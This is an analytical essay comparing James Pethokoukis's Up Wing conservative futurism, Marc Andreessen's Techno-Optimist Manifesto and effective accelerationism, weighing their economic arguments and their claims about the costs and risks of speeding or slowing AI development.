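# James Pethokoukis on Effective Accelerationism and Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto

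## Three pro-technology positions: Up Wing, Techno-Optimism and effective accelerationism

James Pethokoukis is an economic policy analyst at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, and has long advocated faster technological progress. In early October 2023 he published a book, *The Conservative Futurist: How to Create the Sci-Fi World We Were Promised*. Two weeks later the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), a creed of about 5,000 words on technology, markets and artificial intelligence (AI). Pethokoukis welcomed it in his newsletter article *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics* (2023). Andreessen told his readers to study two pseudonymous Twitter accounts whose owners had founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that wants to develop technology,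 especially AI, as fast as possible.

Supporters of all three positions want growth and think modern societies have become too cautious. But the positions have different origins, and their supporters disagree about what growth is for and what to do about its dangers.

### Pethokoukis and the Up Wing

Before joining AEI, Pethokoukis was Washington columnist for Reuters Breakingviews and, earlier, business editor of US News & World Report, according to the Breakthrough Institute's profile, *James Pethokoukis*. Alongside his AEI post, he writes Faster, Please!, a Substack newsletter where he tried out his political vocabulary before the book appeared.

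Pethokoukis defines his central term, "Up Wing", as a "solution-oriented future optimism", the belief that rapid economic growth driven by technological progress can solve big problems and make the world more prosperous. His term for the opposite outlook is "Down Wing", and people who hold it accept limits and sometimes long for them. The two sides differ in where they place the burden of proof as well as in temperament. Down Wingers put it on whoever takes the risk, while Up Wingers put it on whoever defends stasis. For example, a Down Winger would require a company with a new reactor design to show that the design is safe before building it, while an Up Winger would require objectors to show why the country should go on without it.

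Pethokoukis opposes the precautionary principle, commonly understood as the rule that society should hold back a new technology until someone shows it to be safe. *Are You An Up Wing Thinker?*, OSV's guide to his newsletter, contrasts his views with the European Commission's milder wording. That version lets institutions take protective measures under uncertainty, before the full seriousness of a risk is apparent, but does not require anyone to prove safety first. Pethokoukis still objects that such a rule presumes guilt and ignores opportunity cost, the benefits people forgo when an invention never arrives. He prefers what he calls the Proactionary Principle, which encourages bold innovation, managed for maximum human benefit.

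The Up/Down vocabulary comes from *Up-Wingers: A Futurist Manifesto* (1973) by F. M. Esfandiary, an Iranian-born novelist who had worked at the United Nations. Esfandiary later renamed himself FM-2030, after the year he hoped to reach, and died in 2000. He divided people into those who accept the human condition and those who refuse it. Thomas, in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, quotes his complaint that the whole Right-Left establishment was "resigned to humanity's basic predicament", which put conservatives, liberals and radicals alike on the Down side. In a short manifesto that the magazine MahMag reprinted in *FM2030* (2006), Esfandiary called for people to end ageing and death, settle the solar system, and move beyond capitalism, socialism and nations. William Danks, who reviewed the 1973 book in the libertarian magazine Reason under the title *Optimism One; Up-Wingers*,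 had admired Esfandiary's earlier work and was dismayed that he now demanded the abolition of marriage, collective child-rearing, shared possessions and a United Nations council to plan technology.

Pethokoukis kept Esfandiary's vertical axis, the claim that it cuts across the parties, and the enthusiasm for abundant energy and space travel. He dropped the planning, the world institutions and the attack on the family, and he asks for longer healthy lives rather than the abolition of death. In *Forget about Left Wing and Right Wing* (2022), he credits Esfandiary with the term "Up Wing" but traces his own version to Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who turned to optimistic forecasting in the 1970s and expected American capitalism to deliver abundance. He also counts the liberal columnist Ezra Klein, Elon Musk and Andreessen as like-minded, more than a year before Andreessen published his manifesto.

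Although Pethokoukis borrowed the label from Esfandiary, he is a Down Winger by Esfandiary's test because he wants to conserve the existing political and economic order. He told HumanProgress that conservatism means preserving the best of what was inherited, namely liberal democracy and market capitalism, and passing it on. He uses "conservative futurism" to mean fast technological progress within those institutions and under a limited government. His own test, which concerns risk, is closer to a later revision by the transhumanist writers Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska, who, as Thomas recounts, relabelled the two poles "proactionary" and "precautionary".

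### The Great Downshift

According to Pethokoukis, America was an Up Wing country from about 1955 until 1973, when technological progress and economic growth slowed without warning. He calls this slowdown the Great Downshift; other writers call it the Great Stagnation. In a passage from his book quoted in *Has the Great Upshift arrived?* (Pethokoukis, 2024), he ranks it with the Great Depression in importance.

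The growth figures give that argument some support. Pethokoukis (2023) reports in *(Un)Happy 50th Anniversary of the Great Stagnation! But There's Hope!* that real output grew by nearly 4 percent a year in the quarter century after the Second World War, and labour productivity (output per hour of work) by nearly 3 percent. When he wrote in early 2024, productivity had grown by about 1.5 percent a year since 2007. Output per hour doubles in about 23 years at 3 percent growth, but takes about 47 years at 1.5 percent. He saw three strong quarters in 2023 as a possible "Great Upshift", but warned that productivity data are notoriously jumpy.

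The causes of the slowdown matter more to Pethokoukis's politics than its size. *Accelerating to Where?*, a review of his book in The New Atlantis, identifies two kinds of cause in the book. Some were beyond anyone's control, such as wars, energy shocks and the fact that inventors had already made the easier discoveries. Americans caused the others by turning against nuclear power and writing regulations that made reactors, fast trains, supersonic aircraft and city housing hard to build. Changing the burden of proof would address only the second kind. If a shortage of easy discoveries explains most of the Downshift, an Up Wing country could loosen all these rules and still fall short of the pace of the 1960s, unless AI or something like it makes new ideas easier to find.

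### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen co-founded Netscape, which made an early web browser, and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He published his manifesto on 16 October 2023, after a June essay titled "Why AI Will Save the World". The firm still promotes the manifesto. On 1 January 2026, it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a conversation between the firm's two founders about the text, under the label "Perennial".

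Techno-Optimism is Andreessen's name for a creed in which technology and markets are the main source of human welfare. His manifesto consists largely of short sentences that begin "We believe", but it also contains an argument about growth. Andreessen says growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that only technology can sustain growth, because populations in developed countries are shrinking and resource use has physical and political limits. Since "everything good is downstream of growth", everything good depends on technology. He concludes that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology caused.

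Andreessen argues that markets direct technology. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he says prices carry information that no central planner could collect. He cites William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators capture only about 2 percent of the value they create, with the rest going to everyone else. He also holds that David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage guarantees high employment at any level of technology. That claim goes further than Ricardo's reasoning, which shows that a less productive party will still have something worth selling but does not establish at what wage.

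Andreessen uses his most exalted language for AI. He calls it a "universal problem solver", expects an "intelligence takeoff", and wants to join cheap intelligence to cheap energy in a loop that drives both towards infinity. He argues that because AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire, any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, which he describes as "a form of murder". He does not account for people whom a hastily built system might kill.

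Andreessen calls the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine", a phrase he credits to the philosopher Nick Land. He describes it as an engine of perpetual growth that "works for us", and he believes in accelerationism, which he defines as the deliberate propulsion of technological development, to keep it running. Land's own view was much darker, and Andreessen knew it. In an online audio discussion with the e/acc founders in March 2023 (diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* is an informal transcript), he summarised Land as holding that the machine has goals of its own and has enslaved mankind. The manifesto adopts Land's concept but reverses his judgement of it, with little more than assertion as support.

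Andreessen then names the manifesto's enemies, which he says are "not bad people" but bad ideas. He describes a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology and lists the names it has gone under. The first is "existential risk", the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Others include sustainability, corporate reporting standards, social responsibility, the precautionary principle, trust and safety, tech ethics, risk management and de-growth. In a separate paragraph, he calls the precautionary principle "deeply immoral" and blames it for the failure to build nuclear power on a large scale. His other enemies include central planning, bureaucracy, monopolies and regulatory capture. He doesn't estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is or argue that the chance is low.

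Instead of footnotes, Andreessen ends the manifesto with a list of 56 "patron saints". Economists of growth and free markets dominate, among them Adam Smith, Hayek, Paul Romer and Joel Mokyr, but the list also includes Andy Warhol, Friedrich Nietzsche, Land, the Italian Futurist Filippo Tommaso Marinetti and the Ayn Rand character John Galt. Neither Kahn nor Esfandiary appears. The founders of e/acc, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, come first only because the list is alphabetical and "@" sorts before letters. Andreessen insists that Techno-Optimism is a material philosophy, not a political one, and that it has room for left and right. Meyer (2023) disagrees in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

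### Effective accelerationism

Someone using the pseudonym Beff Jezos, a play on Jeff Bezos, announced e/acc on Twitter in May 2022. According to Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back* (2024), the movement grew out of late-night voice chats during the pandemic among technology workers who were bored and frustrated in large companies. Its name is a jab at effective altruism, a utilitarian movement that aims to do the most good and has close ties to AI safety research. In December 2023 Forbes revealed, against his wishes, that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, whom Fortune (2023) describes as a former quantum computing engineer at Google.

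The founding statement of effective accelerationism is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) posted that July. They draw on the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter in a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself to capture more of that energy and dissipate it as entropy, roughly disorder. They infer that futures in which matter has become better at this are exponentially more probable than others. In their account, life is one product of this tendency, and evolution and intelligence refine it. They describe firms and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism, which moves resources to those that use them well, as a form of intelligence. For them, accelerating therefore means following the "will of the universe".

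A second part of the argument is that control slows adaptation. The *Notes* cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. Regulation, on this view, suppresses that variance. In the March 2023 discussion, Beff Jezos gave the example of the pandemic, when China adopted one policy for the whole country while American states tried different ones and could learn from one another.

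Neither strand of the argument supports the conclusion. Even if England is right about the physical tendency, it is only a fact about what happens and gives nobody a duty to speed it up. The argument from Fisher's theorem has a more specific gap, which is that it doesn't cover disasters that would kill everyone. Selection improves a population because the failures drop out and the others carry on, but such a disaster would leave no survivors.

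E/acc differs most from ordinary enthusiasm for technology in its attitude to human beings. The founders write that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Beff Jezos counts himself a post-humanist and expects consciousness to move into non-biological forms in order to spread beyond the solar system. The *Notes* compare insisting on the human form to the mistake of believing that the sun goes round the earth. Both founders object to fear as the main guide, but Asparouhova reports that they have repeatedly supported efforts to align AI with human welfare, which bayeslord calls "reliability engineering".

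Andreessen was less closely tied to the movement than his list of saints suggests. Asked in March 2023 how he had come to e/acc, he replied, according to the diyhpl.us transcript, "I'm not sure if I'm a full effective accelerationist". He called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist". He said most accelerationists on the left and right want to speed things up until they break, whereas he wanted speed because people need more material progress. In his view, the main problem since the 1970s had been stagnation, which turns politics into a fight over how to divide a fixed total. He asked whether that was e/acc, and Beff Jezos answered, "Nailed it."

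That answer suggests that someone can be e/acc in mood without accepting its cosmology. Andreessen had not mentioned entropy or minds without bodies. He had argued from the Great Downshift, as Pethokoukis could have done, and a founder accepted that argument as the whole doctrine.

### The three compared

The founding texts differ most on what progress is for. Pethokoukis and Andreessen both want it for the sake of people, whereas Beff Jezos and bayeslord, the founders of e/acc, could count a future without humans as a success. On risk, however, Andreessen is the most dismissive in print, while Jezos and bayeslord at least say something favorable about alignment research.

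| | Up Wing (Pethokoukis) | Techno-Optimism (Andreessen) | e/acc (Beff Jezos and bayeslord) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What progress is for | A wealthier, healthier and more resilient society | Material abundance, a far larger population, life on Earth and in the stars | The growth of civilisation and intelligence, human or otherwise |
| Who drives it | Entrepreneurs and scientists, with public money behind some of the research | Entrepreneurs in free markets, the "techno-capital machine" | Competing firms and other "meta-organisms", within a process that physics favours |
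| What the state should do | Fund early research and infrastructure, regulate wisely, refuse to shield incumbents | Keep out of economic planning; markets generate the wealth for research, welfare and defence | Leave new technologies to the market, because top-down control fails |
| How to treat risk | Take calculated risks; defenders of stasis bear the burden of proof | Abandon the precautionary principle; treat "existential risk" as a demoralising idea | Keep variance high; do alignment work as engineering, without fear as the guide |

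## What Pethokoukis endorsed in the manifesto

In October 2023, Pethokoukis defended the manifesto in *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*. On 8 November he released a podcast interview with Andreessen, *My chat with Marc Andreessen on the need for techno-optimism*. He said in his introduction that if there was a sentence or even a word in the manifesto that he disagreed with, "I have yet to find it". He repeated the line the next day when he published the transcript, *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*.

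Pethokoukis had some reason to be generous to the manifesto. He was promoting his own book, *The Conservative Futurist* (2023), and recommended the manifesto as a "companion piece" to it. Andreessen had also written a blurb for the book, praising it for showing how growth can solve problems that growth may create. Pethokoukis's warm welcome to Andreessen as a guest is therefore weak evidence that he checked every line of the manifesto. The arguments he made in his own words, or asked Andreessen to defend, are a better guide to what he accepted.

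### From technology to incomes

The manifesto's central argument, which Pethokoukis calls the "Arrow of Prosperity", is that free enterprise supplies technology, which raises productivity, which raises output and, in the long run, everyone's income. Pethokoukis was replying mainly to Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen Is Wrong About Everything*, in which Lucas Ropek called the manifesto a "hodgepodge of bad libertarian economics". Ropek's example was Andreessen's statement that productivity growth is the main driver of growth in output, wages and new jobs. Pethokoukis answered that this was introductory economics, citing the liberal columnist Paul Krugman and Gregory Mankiw's college textbook.

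Few economists would dispute the first step. Pethokoukis quotes an explanation by the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis that rests on diminishing returns. If a country keeps adding machines without adding workers or improving its methods, each new machine eventually adds less output than the one before. In the standard growth model, if capital earns a third of national income, doubling the machinery per worker raises output per worker by only about 26 percent (the cube root of 2 is 1.26). The next 26 percent requires another doubling, so a country can't grow for ever just by adding equipment. But economists measure "technology" here as whatever growth is left after they have counted capital and labour, which includes better management and better laws as well as inventions. The model also gives no timetable for technological progress. Andreessen himself told Pethokoukis that the first paper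 on neural networks dates from 1943, nearly eighty years before ChatGPT.

The second step is that output equals hours worked multiplied by output per hour. Pethokoukis notes that the American labour force is growing more slowly than before, so growth depends more on productivity. If hours grow by 0.5 percent a year and productivity by 1.5 percent, output grows by about 2 percent. If hours stop growing, productivity has to grow by 2 percent to achieve the same result. Yuval Levin, a colleague of Pethokoukis at AEI, argues in *For Whom Shall We Build?* (2024) that technology can sustain growth for a while without growing markets for labour and goods, but not over generations. Andreessen expects abundance to produce more people, but Levin thinks that gets the causality backwards.

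The main dispute is over whether higher output raises incomes. Ropek wrote that there was no evidence that productivity growth is tied to wage growth, and plenty of evidence of the opposite in the United States. That is far too strong, because workers in highly productive countries earn many times what workers in unproductive ones earn, and American pay rose along with productivity for decades after the Second World War. But the lines Pethokoukis quotes from Krugman and Mankiw are about a nation's overall living standards. Pethokoukis himself added the claim that growth raises incomes "for everyone".

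The gap matters because the slogan doesn't distinguish marginal productivity from average productivity. Andreessen says that a market sets wages according to marginal productivity, meaning what one more worker would add to output, whereas the productivity figures in the news are averages. Suppose 100 people in a warehouse ship 1,000 parcels an hour, and the owner installs robots that let ten people ship the same number. Output per worker has risen tenfold, yet an eleventh worker might add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to bid up wages. The other ninety may well find better jobs as goods get cheaper and demand grows, but the theory doesn't guarantee how soon or at what pay.

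Andreessen replied in the interview that if one employer underpays a worker, another will hire that worker away. This works where many employers compete for the same people, but less well in a town with one warehouse. According to a review in City Journal, *Power and Progress*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, argues that shared prosperity is not inevitable and depends partly on workers' bargaining power. Pethokoukis has discussed the book with Johnson on his podcast, according to an MIT notice, but he did not address its argument in his essay on the critics.

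Ropek also denied that unrestrained capitalism makes prices fall, and said that public subsidy is one of the best ways to lower them. A subsidy does lower what the buyer pays, but taxpayers make up the difference. Andreessen gave a better answer on prices than Pethokoukis did. He contrasted television sets, which keep getting cheaper, with health care, education and housing, where he said restrictions had blocked innovation. He said that on current trends a 100-inch television will cost $100 and a four-year degree $1 million. His explanation fits housing fairly well. Education and health care also have another explanation, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. A teacher can't easily teach more pupils each year, but schools must still match the wages that rising productivity allows other employers to pay, so costs would rise even without bad regulations.

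Ropek objected to the last step, that markets produce the technology, because the Pentagon and publicly funded universities had created most of the internet. His objection applies to anyone who thinks private firms do it all, but Pethokoukis had written that government has a big role in early research. Ropek also misread Andreessen, who wrote that markets generate the wealth to pay for research, welfare and defence, not that private firms should deliver them. Andreessen uses Nordhaus's 2 percent estimate to show that innovation is philanthropic, but the estimate is close to the usual argument for public research money, since firms that keep so little of the benefit will invest too little.

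Pethokoukis listed two other attacks, TechCrunch's "When was the last time Marc Andreessen talked to a poor person?" and the Financial Times's "I read Andreessen's 'techno-optimist manifesto' so you don't have to". He quoted from neither, and accused all three outlets of making a cartoonish charge of blind faith in markets and technology. The growth argument is a good reply to TechCrunch's question if the question is about poor countries, but a much weaker one if it is about poor people in a rich country. The Financial Times headline contains no economic claim for him to rebut.

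Pethokoukis was right that much of the manifesto is textbook economics, and Ropek was wrong to dismiss it. But this defence also implies that much of the manifesto isn't new. In *Regarding "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"*, Drezner thinks an aphorism he once applied to another thought leader fits Silicon Valley's thought leaders in general: "What's true (which is a lot) isn't new and what's new isn't true." A reader can accept Mankiw on growth without having a view on how fast companies should develop AI, so Andreessen needed a separate argument about that.

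### Slowing AI and preventable deaths

The argument he used is the manifesto's claim that slowing AI amounts to a form of murder. Pethokoukis told him that the line had bothered some people, but that to him it was "an obvious truth". In restating it, he said that slowing AI was "tantamount to causing preventable deaths", which is milder because it leaves out murder. The argument has four premises:

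1. AI will prevent deaths that people could not otherwise prevent.
2. Slowing AI postpones those benefits, so some people die who would have lived.
3. Those deaths matter as much as deaths that someone causes directly.
4. Developing AI faster will not itself cause as many deaths as it prevents.

Andreessen argues for the first three and leaves out the fourth, although his conclusion depends on it.

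The first premise is plausible for medicine and car crashes, two of his examples. How far the second holds depends on which AI a government slows. Meyer asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. If a rule delayed only the largest general-purpose models, hospitals could keep using their scan-reading software, but the rule could delay discoveries that depend on larger models. Even without a slowdown, new drugs would take time to reach patients because they need clinical trials, however quickly a computer finds them.

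To support the third premise, Andreessen drew on Frédéric Bastiat, a nineteenth-century French economist who contrasted the visible effects of a policy with the unseen ones. He told Pethokoukis that the unseen deaths from holding back AI were "every bit as severe" as shootings. As a precedent, he cited nuclear power, blaming the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for blocking new American plants for forty years. He said that millions of people worldwide die each year from the smoke of wood and other fuels burned at home, because modern energy has not reached them. Bastiat's point is sound, because a death from delay is a real cost and regulators often overlook it. But such a death doesn't make the regulator a murderer, since murder requires an intention to kill. Levin calls this part of the manifesto "embarrassing moral imbecility". Pethokoukis's milder version survives that criticism, but Bastiat's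 principle also applies to the people a future AI disaster might kill, who are equally unseen.

An illustrative calculation shows how much depends on them. Suppose that delaying AI by one year would cost one million lives, and that an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive. These numbers are invented for the example. The delay breaks even, in expected lives, when

reduction in the probability of catastrophe × 8,000,000,000 = 1,000,000

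which gives a reduction of 0.000125, or 0.0125 percentage points. That is one chance in 8,000. If the year's delay lowers the risk by more than that, it saves more lives on average than it costs. Raising the cost of delay helps Andreessen less than one might expect. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. If AI could have saved every one of them, the break-even point would still be only 0.75 percentage points. The calculation also leaves out future generations, and including them would lower the threshold further.

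The argument therefore depends mainly on the fourth premise. Defending it means estimating how large the risk of catastrophe is and how much of it a year's delay would remove. Someone who puts the whole risk below 0.0125 percent can reject the delay on the first set of numbers, because no delay can remove more risk than there is. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent would favour the delay if it removed more than one eightieth of that. But a delay might achieve nothing, or make things worse by letting less careful developers catch up, and then Andreessen's conclusion would hold. A delay could clearly lead to deaths, but whether it would cause more than it prevents is an empirical question, and neither man offered an estimate.

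Andreessen accepted in the interview that AI carries risks, as all new technologies do. He compared it to fire, which is used both for cooking and as a weapon, and said people should press ahead and deal with the harms as they come. But people learned to manage fire by surviving many fires, so the comparison depends on the unsupported assumption that they will survive AI's harms too. E/acc's argument from natural selection also assumes that there will be survivors.

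### Baptists and bootleggers

Pethokoukis asked whether people in the industry who warned of existential risk were sincere, or wanted rules that established companies could cope with and start-ups could not. Andreessen answered with a well-known account of how regulation comes about. He said that Baptists supported Prohibition because they believed alcohol was destroying society, while bootleggers supported it because they stood to make a fortune selling alcohol illegally. In AI, he said, the Baptists are the sincere believers in doom, many of them writers with a taste for science fiction, and the bootleggers are the heads of a few big companies, who want regulation that only two, three or four firms can meet. He cited Dodd-Frank, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, as the model, and said that the same thing was happening openly at Britain's AI Safety Summit.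 Pethokoukis replied "Well now we have 31" when Andreessen mentioned that Wikipedia listed some 30 examples of the pattern.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, introduced the theory in Regulation's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). His example was laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays, rather than Prohibition. Pethokoukis's own institute published the magazine at the time, according to Ballotpedia's *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Yandle also included a third party that Andreessen left out, the regulators, who are content because such a law is easy to administer.

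Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, later described his idea as a "crude theory" of the demand for social regulation and its supply. The theory helps explain who backs a rule and why the rule lasts, but not whether the danger is real. Alcohol damages the liver no matter who profits when the bars close. If Andreessen is right about the companies' motives, legislators have good reason to look hard at licensing schemes that only the largest companies can afford, but those motives are not evidence about whether advanced AI could escape human control.

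The theory also fits campaigns against regulation. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper from George Washington University, applies it to deregulation and finds that the pattern is universal. By that logic, Andreessen is a bootlegger, since his firm invests in AI companies and has an interest in light rules. Pethokoukis is a Baptist, since he believes that growth rescues people from poverty. These roles don't make either man wrong, and the same applies to people who warn about AI.

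### The charge of utopianism

Critics of the manifesto's economics often also called it utopian. Gizmodo found "utopian aspirations" in the passage about markets spiralling upwards forever, and Meyer thought it odd that Andreessen wanted prices near zero but denied being a utopian. Pethokoukis expected the same complaint about his own book. He answered in his essay that he and Andreessen wanted a wealthier, healthier and more resilient world and that this was not a utopian project. He approvingly quoted Andreessen's phrase about doing the best that "fallen humanity" can do.

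In the manifesto, Andreessen claims to hold what the economist Thomas Sowell calls the constrained vision, which takes people to be permanently flawed and looks for modest improvements. Sowell's unconstrained vision holds that the right arrangements could remake society. In the interview, Pethokoukis asked whether Andreessen's talk of abundance and settling the solar system didn't reflect the unconstrained vision. Andreessen replied that he wanted a better world, not a perfect one, and borrowed the economist Brad DeLong's phrase "slouching towards utopia". He said change happens at the margin because a fallible person has to write the code or design the rocket. He described both technologists and the technologies they build as "deeply flawed".

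That answer is fair about means, since neither man proposes a central plan or expects human nature to improve. Levin, who is hard on Andreessen elsewhere, also finds the manifesto mostly resistant to utopianism and sees humility in it. The answer is less convincing about ends. Andreessen promises a technical fix for every material problem and thinks the planet could quite easily support 50 billion people, while Sowell's constrained thinkers expect trade-offs, in which solving one problem usually worsens another.

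The appeal to human weakness has another problem. If technologists and their products are deeply flawed, that is a reason to distrust a wise world government, as Andreessen does, but it is equally a reason to want someone outside the company to check a powerful AI system before its release. Conservatives have traditionally drawn that second lesson about every other kind of power. Levin, also a conservative, thinks that a commitment to the next generation sometimes, though rarely, requires slowing technology down.

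## Where his position differs: government, e/acc and AI risk

### Public money for research

Pethokoukis qualified his case for free markets even while defending the manifesto. In *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*, he gave government "a big role to play", for example in "blue-sky R&D", research with no product in view, which businesses tend not to do. He also wanted government to stop siding with established firms against newcomers. Here he followed the economist Carl Benedikt Frey, who blames millennia of stagnation partly on people who fought labour-saving machines because they feared the upheaval.

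A reader who commented under the essay overstated Andreessen's position by complaining that he "plainly dismisses" public research, but he and Pethokoukis do differ on how research relates to wealth. Andreessen sees markets as making a society rich enough to afford science, while Pethokoukis sees public science as supplying some of the technology that makes it rich. Pethokoukis's view implies that a government that saves money on science gives up later growth.

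He seems to have kept this view under a Republican president. His newsletter, Faster, Please!, sorts each week's news into "Up Wing Things" and "Down Wing Things". In July 2026, *FP! Week In Review #41* included two articles on the Trump administration's harm to American science in its Down Wing list, along with New York's moratorium on large data centres. A list of links is thin evidence, but it suggests that he sees damage to public science, like a ban on building, as an obstacle to progress.

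### Reporting on e/acc

In the spring of 2024, Pethokoukis interviewed Nadia Asparouhova about "Tech Strikes Back", her New Atlantis essay on accelerationism. In PicoBlog's copy of *A Quick Q&A on the 'effective accelerationism' (e/acc) movement*, he introduces e/acc as the opposite of the "doomer" worldview and says its followers advocate unrestricted progress and "breakneck-speed innovation". He notes that critics call them reckless, delusional and even cult-like, then adds, "Cult accusations go both ways, of course". He calls Asparouhova's essay wonderful.

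Pethokoukis's tone is friendly, but he is reporting on the movement here, not joining it. He writes about its followers in the third person and asks how they reconcile their optimism with the risks of AI. In his 2026 newsletters, he still greeted readers as "Up Wingers".

Asparouhova answered that many e/accs would agree that people should develop powerful technology responsibly, but they think developers learn the risks by building and experimenting, and can't design good safety rules without that experience. She also advised judging e/acc by its political function rather than its aphorisms. In her view, the public leans towards caution because technology is unfamiliar and frightening, so e/acc deliberately overcorrects the other way to let voters and policymakers hear both camps before deciding. Without e/acc, she said, "they'd only see the cautious perspective".

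This argument treats e/acc as worth having even if its claims about entropy and the will of the universe are false. Her last point is doubtful, though, because Pethokoukis had argued for faster progress to a general audience for years without any of e/acc's cosmology.

### Whether faster progress is safer

Pethokoukis's own case for speed is about existential risk. He made it in *AI acceleration*, a January 2025 essay in Faster, Please! The essay first discusses Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who forecast human-level AI by the late 2020s in a 165-page analysis published in 2024. Aschenbrenner thought automated researchers could then soon produce superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. His main fear was that superintelligence would give many people cheap access to new weapons of mass destruction.

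Aschenbrenner then wrote a paper, "Existential Risk and Growth", with Philip Trammell of Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. They model how faster technological progress affects the risk of extinction, and conclude that it typically lowers that risk in the long run. Pethokoukis describes two mechanisms: a society that advances faster spends less time in each dangerous stage, and richer societies spend more on safety. Existential risk therefore follows what economists call a Kuznets curve, as pollution often does, rising while a poor society puts growth first and falling once it is rich enough to be careful.

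Some invented numbers show how the first mechanism works. Suppose that a dangerous stage of technology carries a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe each year. If *h* is the yearly risk and *T* the number of years, then

total risk = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

The total risk is about 18 percent over 40 years, or 9.5 percent if society gets through the same stage in 20. But this assumes that going faster doesn't change the yearly risk.

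| Pace | Yearly risk | Years in the dangerous stage | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.5% | 40 | 18.2% |
| Twice as fast, yearly risk unchanged | 0.5% | 20 | 9.5% |
| Twice as fast, yearly risk doubles | 1.0% | 20 | 18.2% |
| Twice as fast, yearly risk trebles | 1.5% | 20 | 26.1% |

Doubling the speed is safer only if it less than doubles the yearly risk.

Pethokoukis's illustration has this problem. He compares progress to a ladder with dangerous rungs, and says that if reaching safe AI takes ten steps, taking them in five years rather than twenty means less exposure. That is right if the danger comes from standing on a rung. While AI can help design a pathogen and nobody has a defence, for example, every extra month adds risk. But if the danger comes from stepping up, as when a company switches on a system it may be unable to control, the time between steps adds no risk. With a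 2 percent chance of disaster at each step, ten steps carry a total risk of about 18 percent at any speed. If hurrying leaves developers less time for testing and raises the chance to 4 percent per step, the total is about 34 percent.

AI probably poses both kinds of danger, so the model can't settle the matter without an estimate of which is larger. Pethokoukis reports Aschenbrenner's warning that racing through an intelligence explosion because of international competition would create extreme risks. In that case speed raises the hazard, and Pethokoukis doesn't say how this affects his argument.

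A different weakness of the wealth mechanism is that somebody has to pay for safety. Aschenbrenner and Trammell write of a "planner", an imaginary decision-maker who acts for everyone and whose willingness to pay rises with prosperity. The nearest thing in real life is a government that taxes and regulates. Pethokoukis half concedes this when he quotes his book on how rich countries solve problems as they arise, "Assuming adequate governance". Timing is also a concern, because industrial countries had decades to get rich before they cleaned up their rivers, whereas AI might bring the wealth and the danger within a few years of each other.

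Pethokoukis ends by telling policymakers that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". Aschenbrenner and Trammell's conclusion is about what is typically true of technology in general, so it supports his warning only if AI is a typical case.

Pethokoukis also gives the opposing view of Stanford economist Chad Jones. Jones finds that people who care a lot about risk should be very cautious about pushing AI forward for economic gain, and that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction. This is because each extra dollar adds less to a person's welfare than the one before. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a life today is worth 6 units and that unlimited wealth would raise it to 7. The gamble breaks even when (1 − risk) × 7 = 6, or at a risk of about 14 percent. If unlimited wealth raised it only to 6.1, the break-even risk would be under 2 percent.

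Jones makes an exception for AI that lengthens life. If it doubled the years people live, at today's standard of living, the prize in this example would be 12 units and the break-even risk 50 percent. Jones's argument is a more careful version of Andreessen's about preventable deaths, because Jones weighs the lives AI might save against those it might end.

### How much risk to accept

Two months later, Pethokoukis (2025), in *The economics of AI apocalypse*, discussed a paper with a far more cautious conclusion. The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner studied "p(doom)", the probability that advanced AI leads to human extinction. They calculate that people who dislike risk as much as research suggests should accept only a chance of extinction below one in 100,000. In February 2025, Metaculus, a forecasting site, put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 9 percent,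 with AI contributing about 8 percentage points, or about 8,000 times that limit. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a social planner would avoid building transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe.

Pethokoukis objects that these results depend on assumptions nobody can prove, and that slight changes to them give different recommendations. He is right that nobody can prove them, but assuming that people worry less about risk doesn't justify pressing on. He himself reports that when Growiec and Prettner assume people worry considerably less, a rational society would still give up over 90 percent of its consumption to prevent extinction by AI.

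His better objection is that the paper neglects the dangers people already face, such as pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids, some of which AI might reduce. The strength of this objection depends on how much risk AI itself adds. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates Pethokoukis quotes, puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at about one in six, with AI responsible for some 10 of the nearly 17 percentage points. On those figures, an AI that removed every other danger would still add more risk than it took away. Someone who thinks AI adds only 1 or 2 points would conclude that such an AI reduces the total risk.

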